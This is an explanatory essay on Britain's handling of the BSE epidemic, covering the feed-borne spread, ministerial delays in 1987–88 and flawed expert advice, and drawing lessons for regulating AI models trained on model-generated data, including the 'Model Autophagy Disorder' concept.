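# What the delayed response to BSE teaches about regulating AI training on model-generated data

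## What was BSE, and why is it compared with training AI on AI output?

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Government scientists in Britain first identified it in November 1986, and within six years it had become an epidemic. It spread because cattle were eating protein from the carcasses of other cattle. Ministers repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe, until 20 March 1996, when they announced that the disease had probably passed to people.

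In 2023 a group of engineers at Rice University in Texas borrowed the disease's nickname for a problem in artificial intelligence (AI). Developers had begun to train new AI models on text and pictures that older models had produced. The group argued that doing this repeatedly would spoil the models, and compared it to the recycling of carcasses that had spread BSE. The comparison is also relevant to regulation, because British officials had to decide what to do about BSE years before anyone could show that it harmed people.

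### A disease that spread through feed

BSE is one of the transmissible spongiform encephalopathies, a group of untreatable diseases that leave the brain full of tiny holes, like a sponge. Scrapie, the form that affects sheep, is endemic in British flocks, and nobody has shown that it infects people. The best-known human form is Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD). BSE causes variant CJD (vCJD) in humans, which doctors began to find in unusually young patients in 1995.

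Most scientists hold that the infectious agent is a prion, a misfolded protein. Cleeland's case study for the International Risk Governance Council, *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom*, describes how prions make the normal proteins around them misfold and clump together until the brain and spinal cord degenerate. Cleeland gives an incubation period of 30 months to eight years, typically about five. In their policy history, *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, van Zwanenberg and Millstone stress that no test in the late 1980s could reliably detect the infection in a live animal before symptoms appeared. The sick cows that vets counted in any year had therefore been infected several years earlier.

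The feed was meat and bone meal. Renderers, the firms that process what abattoirs cannot sell, cooked animal remains, drew off the fat and ground the rest into a dry, protein-rich powder. Feed companies mixed the powder into rations for cattle, pigs and poultry. People had been turning slaughterhouse waste into feed since at least the start of the twentieth century.

An infected cow could look healthy for years, and many were slaughtered before they showed symptoms. The brain and spinal cord, which carry the most infection, went to the renderer with the other waste, and cooking did not reliably destroy the agent. Renderers mixed material from many carcasses, so meal containing one infected animal could reach many others. Some of those caught the disease, and their remains went back to the renderer too. As long as each infected carcass led on average to more than one new infection, each round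 of rendering and feeding infected more cattle than the last. At a hypothetical two new infections per carcass, ten rounds would turn a single case into about a thousand.

Classical BSE, the form behind the British outbreak, does not spread directly between animals, according to the government's *Annual report to Parliament on the monitoring programme for transmissible spongiform encephalopathies* (2026), so without the feed there would have been little to drive an epidemic. Where the first case came from is still unclear. Scientists at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), which both promoted farming and regulated food safety, suspected that scrapie had jumped from sheep to cattle through the feed. Alternatively, BSE may have begun in cattle. A rare "atypical" form seems to arise spontaneously in old cows, and for that reason *Vaccines for prion diseases*, a scientific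 review, treats contamination from cattle as the more likely source. In either case, recycling animal remains into feed spread the disease. The public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips (the Phillips Inquiry) concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) that this practice, "unchallenged over decades, proved a recipe for disaster".

### Timeline

Most of these dates come from Cleeland's chronology.

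- November 1986: scientists at the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory identify the disease.
- 18 July 1988: a ban on feeding ruminant protein to ruminants (cattle, sheep and other animals that chew the cud) comes into force.
- 8 August 1988: the government begins compulsory slaughter of cattle with symptoms, and compensates their owners.
- February 1989: the Southwood Working Party, the first expert committee on BSE, reports.
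- 13 November 1989: a ban on specified bovine offal, meaning brain, spinal cord and certain other cattle tissues, in human food takes effect.
- 10 May 1990: vets confirm a spongiform encephalopathy in a domestic cat, a species that does not catch scrapie.
- 20 March 1996: the government announces that BSE has probably passed to people.
- 26 October 2000: the Phillips Inquiry publishes its report.

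Three years went by between the first diagnosis and the offal ban, and scientific doubt was only part of the reason.

### What it cost

*The European Union summary report on surveillance* lists 184,579 cases of classical BSE in the United Kingdom by the end of 2020. Ireland had the next highest total among the European countries in the report, with 1,656. The British epidemic peaked in 1992, when farmers and vets reported more than 36,000 cases, according to Konold's *BSE* (2025), written for the Animal and Plant Health Agency. The disease reached more than half of UK cattle farms. The authorities also killed 4.4 million cattle as a precaution, most of which had never shown symptoms, according to Cleeland.

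Cases of BSE still occur. The World Organisation for Animal Health gave the whole United Kingdom its safest BSE rating only in June 2025, nearly four decades after the first diagnosis. Fourteen months later, a dead seven-year-old cow in south-west Scotland tested positive in a routine check. According to FarmingUK's *Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case* (2026), officials culled 47 related or neighbouring cattle, all of which tested negative, and spent months on a 54-page investigation but could not establish the source. The investigators considered old contaminated feed in a silo that the farm had removed in 2021, but thought it a highly unlikely source. Britain had tightened its feed ban in August 1996, about two decades before the cow was born.

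In people, the official UK count in February 2025 was 178 deaths from vCJD. Brain tissue examinations had confirmed 123 of them, the other 55 were probable cases, and no patient with the diagnosis was still alive. Worldwide, there have been a little over 230 cases. These numbers are small compared with the exposure. *Animal TSEs and public health*, another review, cites one estimate that about 400,000 infected cattle entered the human food chain and a second, from the national CJD surveillance unit, of more than a million, but does not settle which is more accurate. In the late 1980s, nobody could have predicted so few deaths from so much exposure, or ruled out a great many more. Officials did not know which tissues carried the agent, in what amounts, or whether any dose was safe.

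Cleeland puts the cost of the government's BSE policies at £4.2 billion, plus £25 million for the inquiry and £1.15 billion in losses to the affected industries. Before the crisis, the beef industry was worth a little over £650 million a year. Compensation to vCJD patients and their families was still adding to the total when Cleeland wrote, so the final cost to the Exchequer is higher.

### How AI output gets into AI training

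A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or code resembling the examples its developers trained it on. In the case of a language model, the training program takes a passage of text, has the model assign a probability to every word that might come next, and compares the result with the word that does come next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, so that the right word would get a slightly higher probability another time. After an enormous number of such adjustments the model can write by itself, picking one likely word after another. (In practice the units are fragments of words.)

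Training a model can be written as G = A(D), where D is the training data, A is the training procedure, and G is the resulting model, represented by the outputs it can produce and how probable each one is. Changing D generally changes G, so it matters where the data came from.

Until recently, nearly all AI training data came from people, who wrote the text or took the photographs. Synthetic training data is data that an AI model produced and that developers then use to train the same model, its successor or an unrelated one. *AI's Mad Loops* (Cernea Clark, 2025), an article in Rice University's magazine, lists several good reasons to use it: it is cheaper than real data, its supply is almost unlimited, it poses fewer privacy problems than real medical records, and it sometimes improves a model's performance. Developers are also running short of fresh human material.

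Much of this use is deliberate. In distillation, a developer has a strong model (the "teacher") answer many questions, then trains another model (the "student"), usually a smaller and cheaper one, to imitate the answers. The student can learn much of what the teacher can do at a fraction of the cost, but it can also learn the teacher's mistakes, because it is trained to imitate right and wrong answers alike.

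Another deliberate method uses problems whose answers a computer can check. A model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, or many versions of a short program. Software compares each solution with a known answer, or runs each program against a set of tests, and the developer trains only on the attempts that pass. Unlike plain imitation, this adds information from outside the model about which attempts were right. The method works best where right and wrong are easy to tell apart, so it suits arithmetic much better than history essays or medical advice.

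Synthetic data also gets into training by accident. Developers collect much of their training text and images from the web, so they also pick up some of the large amount of AI output that people now publish there, often without a label. *MONAL* (2024), a study of how AI output circulates, distinguishes automated pipelines, in which models both generate and filter the data, from the slower circulation in which people choose which outputs to pass on. Those choices also filter the data, because people tend to share what reads well or looks good, which is not necessarily what is accurate or typical.

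For a regulator, the main difference between deliberate and accidental training on model output is whether the developer knows where the data came from. A developer who distils a model knows which model produced the data and can record, test and discard it. A developer who has scraped the web usually cannot tell which pages a machine wrote, let alone which machine. Deliberate use can also lead to accidental use, because once someone posts one company's carefully checked synthetic text online, another company can scrape it without knowing its origin.

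### Model Autophagy Disorder

The comparison with BSE goes back to the Rice group's 2023 paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, by Sina Alemohammad, Richard Baraniuk and six colleagues. They trained successive generations of image generators on data that included the output of earlier generations, and reported that quality or diversity declined unless each generation received enough fresh real data. Other researchers were calling this sort of decline "model collapse". Baraniuk told Cernea Clark that the group found Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD (autophagy is Greek for self-eating), "more apt, by analogy with mad cow disease".

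The term has an exact meaning, which *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, a later paper on image generators, restates. Take a series of models G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on, each trained on data that includes samples from the ones before. The 2024 paper calls such a series a self-consuming, or autophagous, loop. Now choose a way to measure the distance between what a model produces and some reference, normally the real data. The process is MAD if the expected distance grows with each generation:

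E[dist(Gₜ, p)] increases with t,

where p is the reference distribution, t is the number of the generation, and E stands for the average over the chance involved in sampling and training.

Under this definition, a loop of models training on one another's output counts as MAD only if the models get worse. The definition doesn't specify how fast or how severe the decline must be, so it covers both a series of models that drifts very slightly from the real data each time and one that ends in gibberish. A regulator would be unlikely to treat the two alike. The result may also depend on which distance measure is used, because a model can keep producing sharp, convincing pictures while the variety among them shrinks.

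The name has stuck, along with the shorter "going mad". *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) traces the phrase to BSE, with a footnote on cattle that ate the remains of infected cattle. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a review, uses "AI autophagy" for the practice as a whole. The name refers to the recycling of output as input, which can carry a fault from one round into the next. It is not evidence that these faults are dangerous or that they multiply as prions did, and researchers disagree about how readily models degrade outside the laboratory.

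Regulators will have to choose before that disagreement ends, as MAFF did. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensating farmers for the visibly sick cows of 1987 and early 1988, to keep them out of human food, would have cost about £1.5 million. Eliminating the disease would have meant slaughtering almost the entire national herd, at a cost of £12–15 billion. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that better science alone would never have been enough for ministers to decide where to settle between those extremes. For synthetic training data, the options range from asking developers to record where their data came from, through compulsory testing, to limiting or banning some uses.

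## When did British officials know enough to act on BSE?

Until August 1988 a British farmer could sell a cow with the symptoms of BSE for people to eat. Government scientists had identified the disease 21 months earlier. Stopping these sales was about the cheapest measure available to the government, and MAFF's own officials recommended it almost six months before it happened. The Phillips Inquiry later collected the ministry's internal papers, which document the delay almost month by month.

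### Secrecy in 1987

According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, as soon as MAFF's veterinary officials had a diagnosis of BSE in late 1986, they saw that it might pass to people, but they thought the probability acceptably small. In December, staff at the Central Veterinary Laboratory came under what one of them later called "strict confidentiality" about discussing the disease with outsiders. In the first half of 1987, the ministry restricted information about BSE even within the State Veterinary Service, the government's network of vets.

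Lord Phillips explained this embargo in an April 2001 talk, which the Foundation for Science and Technology (2001) printed in its journal. The scientists were reluctant to announce a new disease until they were sure of it and their peers had reviewed the work. Phillips found that caution understandable but noted that it conflicts with the public's interest in hearing promptly about a possible hazard. Officials also feared that foreign buyers of British meat and livestock would overreact, but Phillips said the buyers "did not react strongly enough".

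Ministers first heard of BSE on 5 June 1987, when the Chief Veterinary Officer, Howard Rees, sent a note to a junior agriculture minister, Donald Thompson. The Herald's *Officials feared public alarm about BSE* quotes a confidential memo that Thompson received the next month from J C Suich, head of MAFF's Animal Health Division. Suich feared that bad publicity would bring "hysterical demands" for drastic measures, which might lead other countries to ban British cattle, semen and embryos. (Van Zwanenberg and Millstone attribute almost the same words to the Chief Veterinary Officer.) Until more was known, Suich recommended no action beyond trying to keep the publicity "well-informed and not unduly alarmist".

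Sir Michael Franklin, MAFF's most senior civil servant until October 1987, defended his colleagues in evidence to the inquiry. He said that people easily misunderstand a new phenomenon when so little is known about it, and that the wish to avoid alarm was "not the only one or the primary one" of the officials' concerns. This is a reasonable defence of saying little in public in the summer of 1987, but a weaker defence of MAFF's failure to collect information at the time.

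Owners and vets must by law report any suspected case of a "notifiable" disease. Making BSE notifiable would have cost little, and the agriculture ministry (MAFF) would have learned how many cattle were falling ill and where. Officials at first decided against it, partly because, as one of them put it, the step "might imply to the general public we know something they don't", such as that meat or milk was dangerous. MAFF therefore had to judge the size of the epidemic from the cases that people chose to report. The government later told Parliament that it made BSE notifiable on 21 June 1988, once vets had firmly established the symptoms and how to confirm them in brain tissue (Hansard, 1989). That may have been part of the reason for the delay, but the official's remark was about what the public would think, not about diagnosis.

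The embargo did not last, and Phillips gave John Gummer, then a minister at MAFF, much of the credit for ending it. Even so, most doctors, most research scientists and the senior people in other departments did not learn about BSE until early 1988.

### The minister says no

By the end of 1987 BSE cases were increasing and farmers were still sending sick animals to the abattoir. A peer, Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, seems to have been the first to ask whether these animals were safe to eat. MAFF did not know. Early in 1988 the under-secretary in charge of its Animal Health Group told colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

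In February the officials changed their advice. Suich, who had recommended doing nothing in July, drafted a submission advising ministers to slaughter cattle with symptoms and compensate their owners. The number of sick cattle had grown and the press had begun to take an interest. According to Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, the officials also argued privately that if BSE later turned out to infect people, the public would hold the government responsible for having had no slaughter policy.

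The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, rejected the advice, and his private secretary recorded his reasons. MacGregor did not see how MAFF could go ahead without "being clear where the offsetting savings are coming from", meaning what it would cut to pay for the compensation. He also worried about setting a precedent, because the officials had argued that slaughter with compensation would help to stem the spread of the disease, and MAFF was "strongly and publicly" rejecting the same argument from sugar beet growers. Finally, he thought slaughter would make the export position "much worse, not better".

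In the passages that van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote, MacGregor did not dispute that the sick cattle might be dangerous to eat. His second reason concerned the spread of disease among cattle, and he did not answer the officials' point about people. Nick Brown, the agriculture minister in 2001, told the Commons in a debate on the inquiry's report that ministers in MacGregor's department had known of officials' worries about human health since 24 February 1988 and had not shared them with the public (Hansard, 2001). Brown was a Labour minister describing a Conservative government, but he said he was limiting his criticisms to what the inquiry had found.

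After ministers refused to remove the sick cattle from the food chain, their officials advised them to get the Chief Medical Officer's support for that decision. The Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson at the Department of Health, was the government's senior doctor and responsible for advising it on public health. Acheson (1998), in *Witness Statement*, says he first heard of BSE on 3 March 1988, in a letter from Derek Andrews, who had succeeded Franklin as MAFF's top official. Acheson therefore learned of a possible threat to public health well over a year after the vets, and only because MAFF wanted his backing for a decision it had already made.

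Acheson insisted on an expert committee, and in April the government appointed one under Sir Richard Southwood, professor of zoology at Oxford. While the committee was waiting to meet, senior government advisers attended a meeting at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, whose participants concluded that BSE "may be transmissible to humans", by analogy with scrapie and CJD. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone know of no earlier official document that rates the chance of transmission to humans as more than remote.

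On 20 June 1988, the day it first met, the Southwood Working Party advised that cattle with symptoms should no longer go into human or animal food, and that farmers should receive compensation. In early July, Thompson told the Commons that the government accepted the advice, in reply to an MP who had asked whether butchers could sell uncooked brains from infected cattle. Farmers would get half of an animal's market value, according to Hansard (1988), and compulsory slaughter began on 8 August.

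The government's later accounts start in June 1988. In November an opposition MP asked which organisation had first raised the need for compensation. Thompson answered that the possibility "was first raised at a meeting held on 1 June" between his officials and several farming and veterinary bodies (Hansard, 1988). The question was about outside organisations, so this answer may be defensible, but a reader would not learn from it that MAFF's own officials had recommended slaughter with compensation in February and that the minister had refused. In May 1989 the government told Parliament that it had "acted promptly" on Southwood's advice. The first compulsory slaughter came seven weeks after that advice, which was fairly prompt, but the delay from the officials' advice was more than three times as long.

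### "Don't know" as a reason to act

Phillips argued in his 2001 talk that Lord Montagu's question had three possible answers: yes, no and don't know. MAFF's answer was "don't know", and Phillips thought that if nobody could say whether sick cattle were safe to eat, people should not have been eating them. Instead, MAFF passed the question to the Department of Health. Acheson and his advisers did not know either, so the working party was set up.

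The working party couldn't answer the question any better, and it recommended destroying the carcasses because of that uncertainty. Phillips concluded that the government "could and should" have made this decision at least six months earlier, by about December 1987.

In those six months the government learned of more cases, and by the end of March Andrews was telling MacGregor that a link with feed looked increasingly clear. But that was evidence about how cattle caught BSE. The meeting in May relied on an analogy with scrapie and CJD to judge whether people could catch it, and scientists had seen the resemblance to scrapie when they first examined the brains of sick cows. No experiment had settled the question. The case for removing the animals in June was therefore much the same as it had been in December.

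MacGregor could have stopped the sales while he waited for the doctors' opinion. A defender could say that a minister ought to ask doctors before taking a step that would frighten the public, but MacGregor could have lifted the ban if the experts had decided it was unnecessary. Lifting it would have meant some compensation and some embarrassment, whereas nobody could recall meat that people had already eaten.

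US regulators had already acted on this sort of uncertainty. In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture decided that the carcasses of sheep and goats with scrapie, or exposed to it, should not go into human or animal food. One of its reasons, probably the main one, was to protect other flocks. It was also concerned about a possible link between scrapie and CJD, though nobody had shown that one existed. Britain took no similar action.

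As a general rule, though, "don't know" would justify too many bans. Officials also did not know whether milk was safe, or beef from healthy-looking cattle, any of which might have been incubating the disease. Under that rule, the government would have had to take nearly all British beef and dairy products off the shelves. Phillips's argument is convincing for the sick cows because more was known about them. They had a fatal brain disease that looked like other diseases of its type, including one in humans, and a vet could identify them. There were also few enough of them that removing them was cheap. Phillips's argument depends on that low cost, though his three answers don't mention it.

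MacGregor shares the blame for the six-month delay with MAFF's officials. If Phillips is right about December, the officials were about two months late in recommending slaughter, and the minister's refusal accounts for most of the remaining delay. Even if Phillips is too severe, in February the people in government who knew most about the disease advised ministers to act.

### The price of acting

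About 1,200 cases were recorded in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and farmers sold most of the animals for human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate from these cases that compensating the farmers would have cost £1.5 million, at no more than £1,000 an animal. But 1,200 animals at that rate come to at most £1.2 million. They do not explain the remaining £300,000, though they say the true number of cases was almost certainly higher, because nobody had to report the disease. About 1,500 animals at £1,000 each would give their total. At the half-value rate that the government adopted in July 1988, compensation for the recorded cases would have cost £600,000 or less.

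Eradicating BSE would have cost an estimated £12–15 billion because farmers had used the feed so widely. Nobody could tell which batches had carried the infection. Almost all dairy herds had eaten feed containing meat and bone meal, and most beef cattle came from dairy herds, so nearly all the country's cattle would have had to be slaughtered. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone assume a herd of about 12 million and compensation of £865 a head, the rate farmers received in 1996, for a total of about £10.4 billion in compensation. Slaughter, incineration and the effect on jobs make up the rest of the estimate, which is 8,000 to 10,000 times the cost of removing the sick animals.

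Between these extremes, the government could have introduced the offal ban earlier, and it could have kept every animal from an affected herd out of human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that both measures would have reduced the risk substantially without much public money, though they do not estimate the cost of each separately.

In February 1988 MacGregor could not be sure that the bill for sick cattle would stop at £1.5 million, and it would in fact have gone higher. At one stage officials expected cases to level off at 300 to 400 a month, a forecast that Phillips later called unsound. At £1,000 an animal, that would have cost between £3.6 million and £4.8 million a year. At the same rate, the more than 36,000 cases in 1992, the peak of the epidemic, would have cost about £36 million. These sums were significant for a ministry that had to find savings elsewhere, but tiny compared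 with the cost of slaughtering the herd. Exports were a more serious worry, since they were worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year and a slaughter policy could have alarmed the buyers. On Phillips's account the buyers were hard to alarm, but MacGregor did not know that.

This early decision would have left most infected cattle in the food supply, because they looked healthy. Removing each cow with symptoms would still have mattered a lot, since a cow at that stage is at the end of the incubation period and highly infectious. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite Dealler's 1996 estimate that people ate 30,000 infected cattle, all at least halfway through the average incubation period, between mid-1988, when Southwood's group gave its advice, and the end of 1989.

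Nobody could have counted these animals directly, so researchers generally estimate their number by working backwards from the cattle that fell ill later. With an average incubation of about five years, a cow that became sick in 1991 had probably caught the disease around 1986 and was more than halfway through incubation by the end of 1988. Other cattle of the same age had eaten similar feed but were slaughtered before they could show symptoms, and data on the ages at which farmers slaughter cattle show roughly how many there were. The result depends on the assumed incubation period and on how many cases farmers failed to report. The figure is far below the estimates of 400,000 or more for the whole epidemic because it leaves out animals in the early stages of infection and covers only about a year and a half.

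A ban on eating sick cattle in December 1987 would not have removed any of these healthy-looking animals from the food supply. Only a measure that applied to all cattle, such as the offal ban, could have reduced the danger from them. No one can say how many of the later deaths came from sick cows eaten before August 1988. Refusing to ban sick cattle was still a serious failure, because the ban was cheap, the animals were easy to identify and the minister's own officials had asked for it.

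### Did MAFF favour the farmers?

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think that MAFF's duties to promote farming and to keep food safe conflicted, and that the government "covertly subordinated" public health to agricultural sales while also trying to limit state intervention and public spending. For the early years, they rely largely on the documents already described: Suich's July memo, the remark about making the disease notifiable, and MacGregor's reasons for refusing to slaughter.

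They also point out that Britain kept exporting meat and bone meal after its own feed ban of 1988. Exports to the rest of the European Community rose from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989, and some of the meal was fed to cattle. In the summer of 1989 the European Commission asked Britain to stop these exports, and Britain refused. In 2001 a committee of French senators asked Phillips why the exports had continued. He replied that Britain was still selling the meal at home for pigs and poultry, and had told the other member states about the outbreak and its suspected cause. This shows that Britain did not hide the danger from them, but not that MAFF gave much weight to the health of foreign cattle, or of the people who ate them, against the renderers' sales.

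The inquiry, which had read the same government papers and taken evidence from more than 600 witnesses, judged the government more favourably. It described the government as "anxious to act in the best interests of human health", and found that MAFF did not have a policy of favouring producers at the expense of consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find it hard to see how the evidence fits either finding. Their account is selective, as they acknowledge, and a short case study can make a pattern look neater than it was. Nobody disputes that the documents are genuine, but there is disagreement about what they show about the people who wrote them.

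Van Zwanenberg and Millstone have the stronger argument about the decision of February 1988. The reasons MacGregor gave at the time were about money, precedent and exports, with little sign of concern for human health. "Favouring producers" doesn't quite describe the decision, though, because MacGregor was refusing to pay farmers. The policy protected public money and the reputation of British beef, and it helped individual farmers mainly by letting them go on selling sick cows.

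Other evidence also suggests that saving money mattered as much as any loyalty to farming. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reports Southwood's testimony that before his group began work, Andrews had said he hoped its recommendations "would not lead to any increase in public expenditure". Andrews challenged this in a letter to the inquiry, saying that no record supported it. Southwood was recalling the remark ten years later, so his testimony is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with what MacGregor's private secretary wrote down. The government was also reluctant to regulate before BSE appeared. In 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had recommended minimum processing standards for renderers, because recycling animal waste into feed could spread disease. The new Conservative government withdrew the proposed rules as unnecessary and too restrictive. It is unclear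 whether they would have slowed the epidemic.

Some evidence also supports the inquiry's view. The officials who recommended slaughter worked for MAFF, so its double role did not stop them from giving the right advice, even if fear of blame helped to prompt it. Most of them seem to have believed that BSE was unlikely to infect people, and the documents contain no sign that they allowed the sale of meat they knew to be harmful.

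The inquiry also warned against hindsight. Its terms of reference required it to judge the response "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time". Anyone who knows that BSE went on to kill 178 people in Britain will find the warnings of 1987 more obvious than they were to an official reading them among many other papers. This is a good reason to be lenient about the first months, when there were few cases and the scientists were still checking their findings, but it does less to excuse MacGregor. Phillips's criticism of the delay would stand even if BSE had proved harmless to people, because it rests on what MAFF knew, and admitted internally that it did not know, by the winter of 1987–88.

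The double role probably did more damage by limiting who assessed the risk than through anyone's bad intentions. For more than a year, everyone who weighed the risk to people worked for a department that also had to consider beef exports. When the Chief Medical Officer finally heard about the disease, he took no immediate step to remove the sick cattle, but he insisted on the committee that got them removed. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report a similar pattern abroad: countries that housed farm promotion and consumer protection in the same institution, such as Ireland, generally took fewer precautions than those that separated them, such as Austria. Ireland also had a large beef trade to protect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining the two roles. After 1997, the British government nonetheless came to accept that MAFF's remit was fundamentally contradictory, and it moved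 responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, whose main objective was consumer protection.

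## How did scientific advice on BSE go wrong?

On the day it first met, the Southwood Working Party advised the government to destroy cattle with symptoms of BSE. Eight months later, in February 1989, it published a report that rated the risk to human health as "remote". That rating was the basis of government policy until March 1996, according to Farmers Weekly, so for seven years ministers could say they were following scientific advice. But the scientists' estimate depended on conditions they had not stated, and they based their recommendations partly on what they thought MAFF would accept.

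### The reasoning behind "remote"

The working party thought BSE had probably come from scrapie, through sheep remains in cattle feed. Scrapie had been present in British sheep for more than 200 years without any evidence that it infected people. The group reasoned that if BSE behaved the same way, it was "most unlikely that BSE would have any implications for human health". They also expected cattle to be a "dead-end host", an animal that catches a disease but does not pass it on.

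The 200 years of experience with scrapie was reasonable evidence about sheep. It was evidence about BSE only if BSE came from scrapie and had kept scrapie's inability to infect people, and nobody had tested either assumption. The obvious way to test the first was to give cattle feed deliberately infected with scrapie and see whether they developed BSE. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, British scientists did not start this experiment until 1996. Experiments published in 1987 had already provided evidence against the second assumption. They indicated that once a strain of scrapie had jumped to a new species, nobody could predict which other species it could infect.

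Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the scientists were 80 per cent sure that BSE came from scrapie, and 80 per cent sure that, if it did, it still could not infect people. The chance of both being true is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. That leaves a 36 per cent chance that the history of scrapie was no guide to the danger. In that case BSE might still have been harmless to people, but the scientists would have needed some other reason to think so.

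The prediction that cattle would be dead-end hosts did not follow from the comparison with scrapie. Scientists already knew that ewes could pass scrapie to their lambs, which if anything suggested that cows might infect their calves. The working party was right that cattle do not spread classical BSE directly to one another, but wrong that they would be dead-end hosts, since cats and people caught the disease by eating infected material.

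"Remote" was also ambiguous. It could mean that BSE probably could not infect people, or that it could but was unlikely to make any one beef eater ill. Britain's later experience fits the second meaning, because people ate hundreds of thousands of infected cattle and 178 died. A minister deciding whether to ban cattle brains from food would need to know which meaning was intended, because a tiny risk per meal can still kill many people when a whole country is exposed to it.

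The estimate also assumed that the government would take the precautions the working party recommended. *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* (Farrar and Davis, 2000), a Times Higher Education article on the Phillips Inquiry's findings, reports that the inquiry criticised the working party for not making this clear, or explaining how far it had relied on the link with scrapie. A reader could easily think "remote" described the risk from beef in general. Relaxing the precautions because the risk was "remote" would have removed one of the conditions the estimate depended on.

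### What happened to the warning

The working party warned that if its assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". On the day the report came out, the government summarised it in reply to a question from Lord Fanshawe of Richmond. According to Hansard, the summary gave the reassuring conclusion first and then said that if the assessment proved incorrect "the implications would be serious", leaving out "extremely". The Commons received nearly the same text on 10 March, also without that word (Hansard, 1989).

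Losing one adverb did little damage, and both Houses of Parliament were at least told that the scientists might be wrong. It did more damage when people later cited the report's conclusion repeatedly without the warning. According to Farrar and Davis, the inquiry also blamed MAFF and the Department of Health for reviewing the report too hastily to notice its faults.

Much of the government's later failure to explain the risk stems from this first assessment. If scientists state the assumptions behind an estimate, other people can tell when it needs revising. Suppose the working party had written that the risk was remote provided that BSE came from scrapie and could infect only the species that scrapie infects. The diagnosis of a spongiform encephalopathy in a cat in May 1990 would then have been an obvious reason to reconsider, because cats do not catch scrapie. Instead, Keith Meldrum, who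 had succeeded Rees as Chief Veterinary Officer, gave his minister the impression that the cat's illness probably had nothing to do with BSE, and the inquiry criticised him for it.

Clearer advice alone would not have been enough, though. In the same month, SEAC, the standing expert committee the government had set up that year, told policy-makers that ruling out a risk to people could not be justified on what was then known. Although this advice was hard to misread, ministers went on telling the public that beef was safe.

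### "A no-goer"

The working party wanted sick cattle destroyed but recommended no general controls on meat from infected cattle that still looked healthy. The simplest such control would have been to keep the brains and other high-risk tissues of all cattle out of food. The report treated offal as safe for adults but not for babies, and the inquiry thought Acheson should have questioned that distinction.

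In March 1996, after the government had announced the probable link with vCJD, Southwood told New Scientist why his group had not proposed a ban on all cattle brains. "We felt it was a no-goer," he said in the interview, which van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote. He added that MAFF already considered the group's proposals "pretty revolutionary". Farmers Weekly reported that he also told the inquiry he had worried about being pilloried for wasting public money.

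Southwood's group may have been trying to protect the measures it thought it could get. Advisers who ask for too much can lose influence, and the group had already made MAFF pay for slaughter. But readers of the report could not tell that political feasibility had affected the recommendations. They would naturally conclude that experts had considered the risk from eating the brains of healthy-looking cattle and seen no need to keep them out of adults' food. If the group had written that a wider ban would reduce the risk but that ministers might find it too costly or too alarming, ministers would have had to decide whether to impose one and defend their decision.

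The group's political judgement also soon proved wrong. In 1988 it had thought a ban on bovine offal in human food was impossible, but MAFF banned specified bovine offal nine months after the group's report appeared. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone attribute the change partly to commercial pressure. One of the government's expert advisers told officials in confidence that he had done private consultancy work for the pet food industry and had recommended keeping bovine offal out of its products. Pet food companies and makers of meat products then told MAFF that they would remove the offal whatever the government did, and ministers did not want to be upstaged.

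### The spinal cord misunderstanding

The offal ban covered the spinal cord but did not address what would happen to any cord that slaughterhouse workers failed to remove. After butchers have cut the meat from a carcass, machines can strip the remaining scraps from the bones under pressure. This produces mechanically recovered meat, a cheap paste used in products such as burgers and sausages. Backbones went into these machines, so fragments of spinal cord left in the bone could end up in the paste.

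MAFF knew before the ban took effect that mechanically recovered meat might be dangerous. At a meeting in September 1989, officials acknowledged that several of the people they had consulted had raised the problem. According to the minutes, which van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote, those present also saw that they might easily "have to concede the possible dangers of material other than those listed". If MAFF banned the meat because it contained scraps of nervous tissue, people might ask about the nerves in ordinary cuts, and butchers could not remove most of those nerves. The minutes record that those present agreed "not to raise it".

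In 1990 SEAC considered the contamination of the backbone with spinal cord. MAFF officials had said that some contamination was inevitable, but the committee's members had seen the cord come out cleanly in a slaughterhouse demonstration and believed that removing it was easy. They therefore advised that no further action was needed. As Farrar and Davis explain, the scientists meant that there was no contamination to worry about. The officials, who knew that there was contamination, thought the scientists meant it was harmless.

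The officials had treated two questions as one, though they needed different experts. Meat inspectors could have found out how much spinal cord was left in the backbone on an ordinary working day by examining a sample of carcasses. Specialists in brain diseases were the right people to ask whether that amount could infect someone, though in 1990 nobody knew. A demonstration in front of visiting scientists was poor evidence of how much cord was usually left, since workers who are being watched are likely to take more care than workers trying to keep up with a production line. In his 2001 talk, Phillips called the reliance on SEAC's views about slaughterhouse practice "a striking example" of questions that did not match a committee's expertise.

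If SEAC had written down its reason, for example "No action is needed, because the cord comes out whole," an official who knew better might have noticed the misunderstanding and objected. The inquiry also found that scientists and officials had not questioned other assumptions, including one about how much infected material was needed to transmit the disease. The government did not stop the use of cattle backbones for mechanically recovered meat until December 1995.

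### Too many questions for a part-time committee

The inquiry found that the government asked SEAC for policy advice on almost every decision about BSE, "contrary to the expectations, and to some extent the wishes, of its members". The members were part-time, and at some meetings the agenda was too long for them to read the papers properly beforehand or discuss them adequately on the day. Phillips said in his talk that in these conditions civil servants tend to do a committee's "pre-thinking" and write papers that point it towards particular conclusions. The government could then present those conclusions as independent advice.

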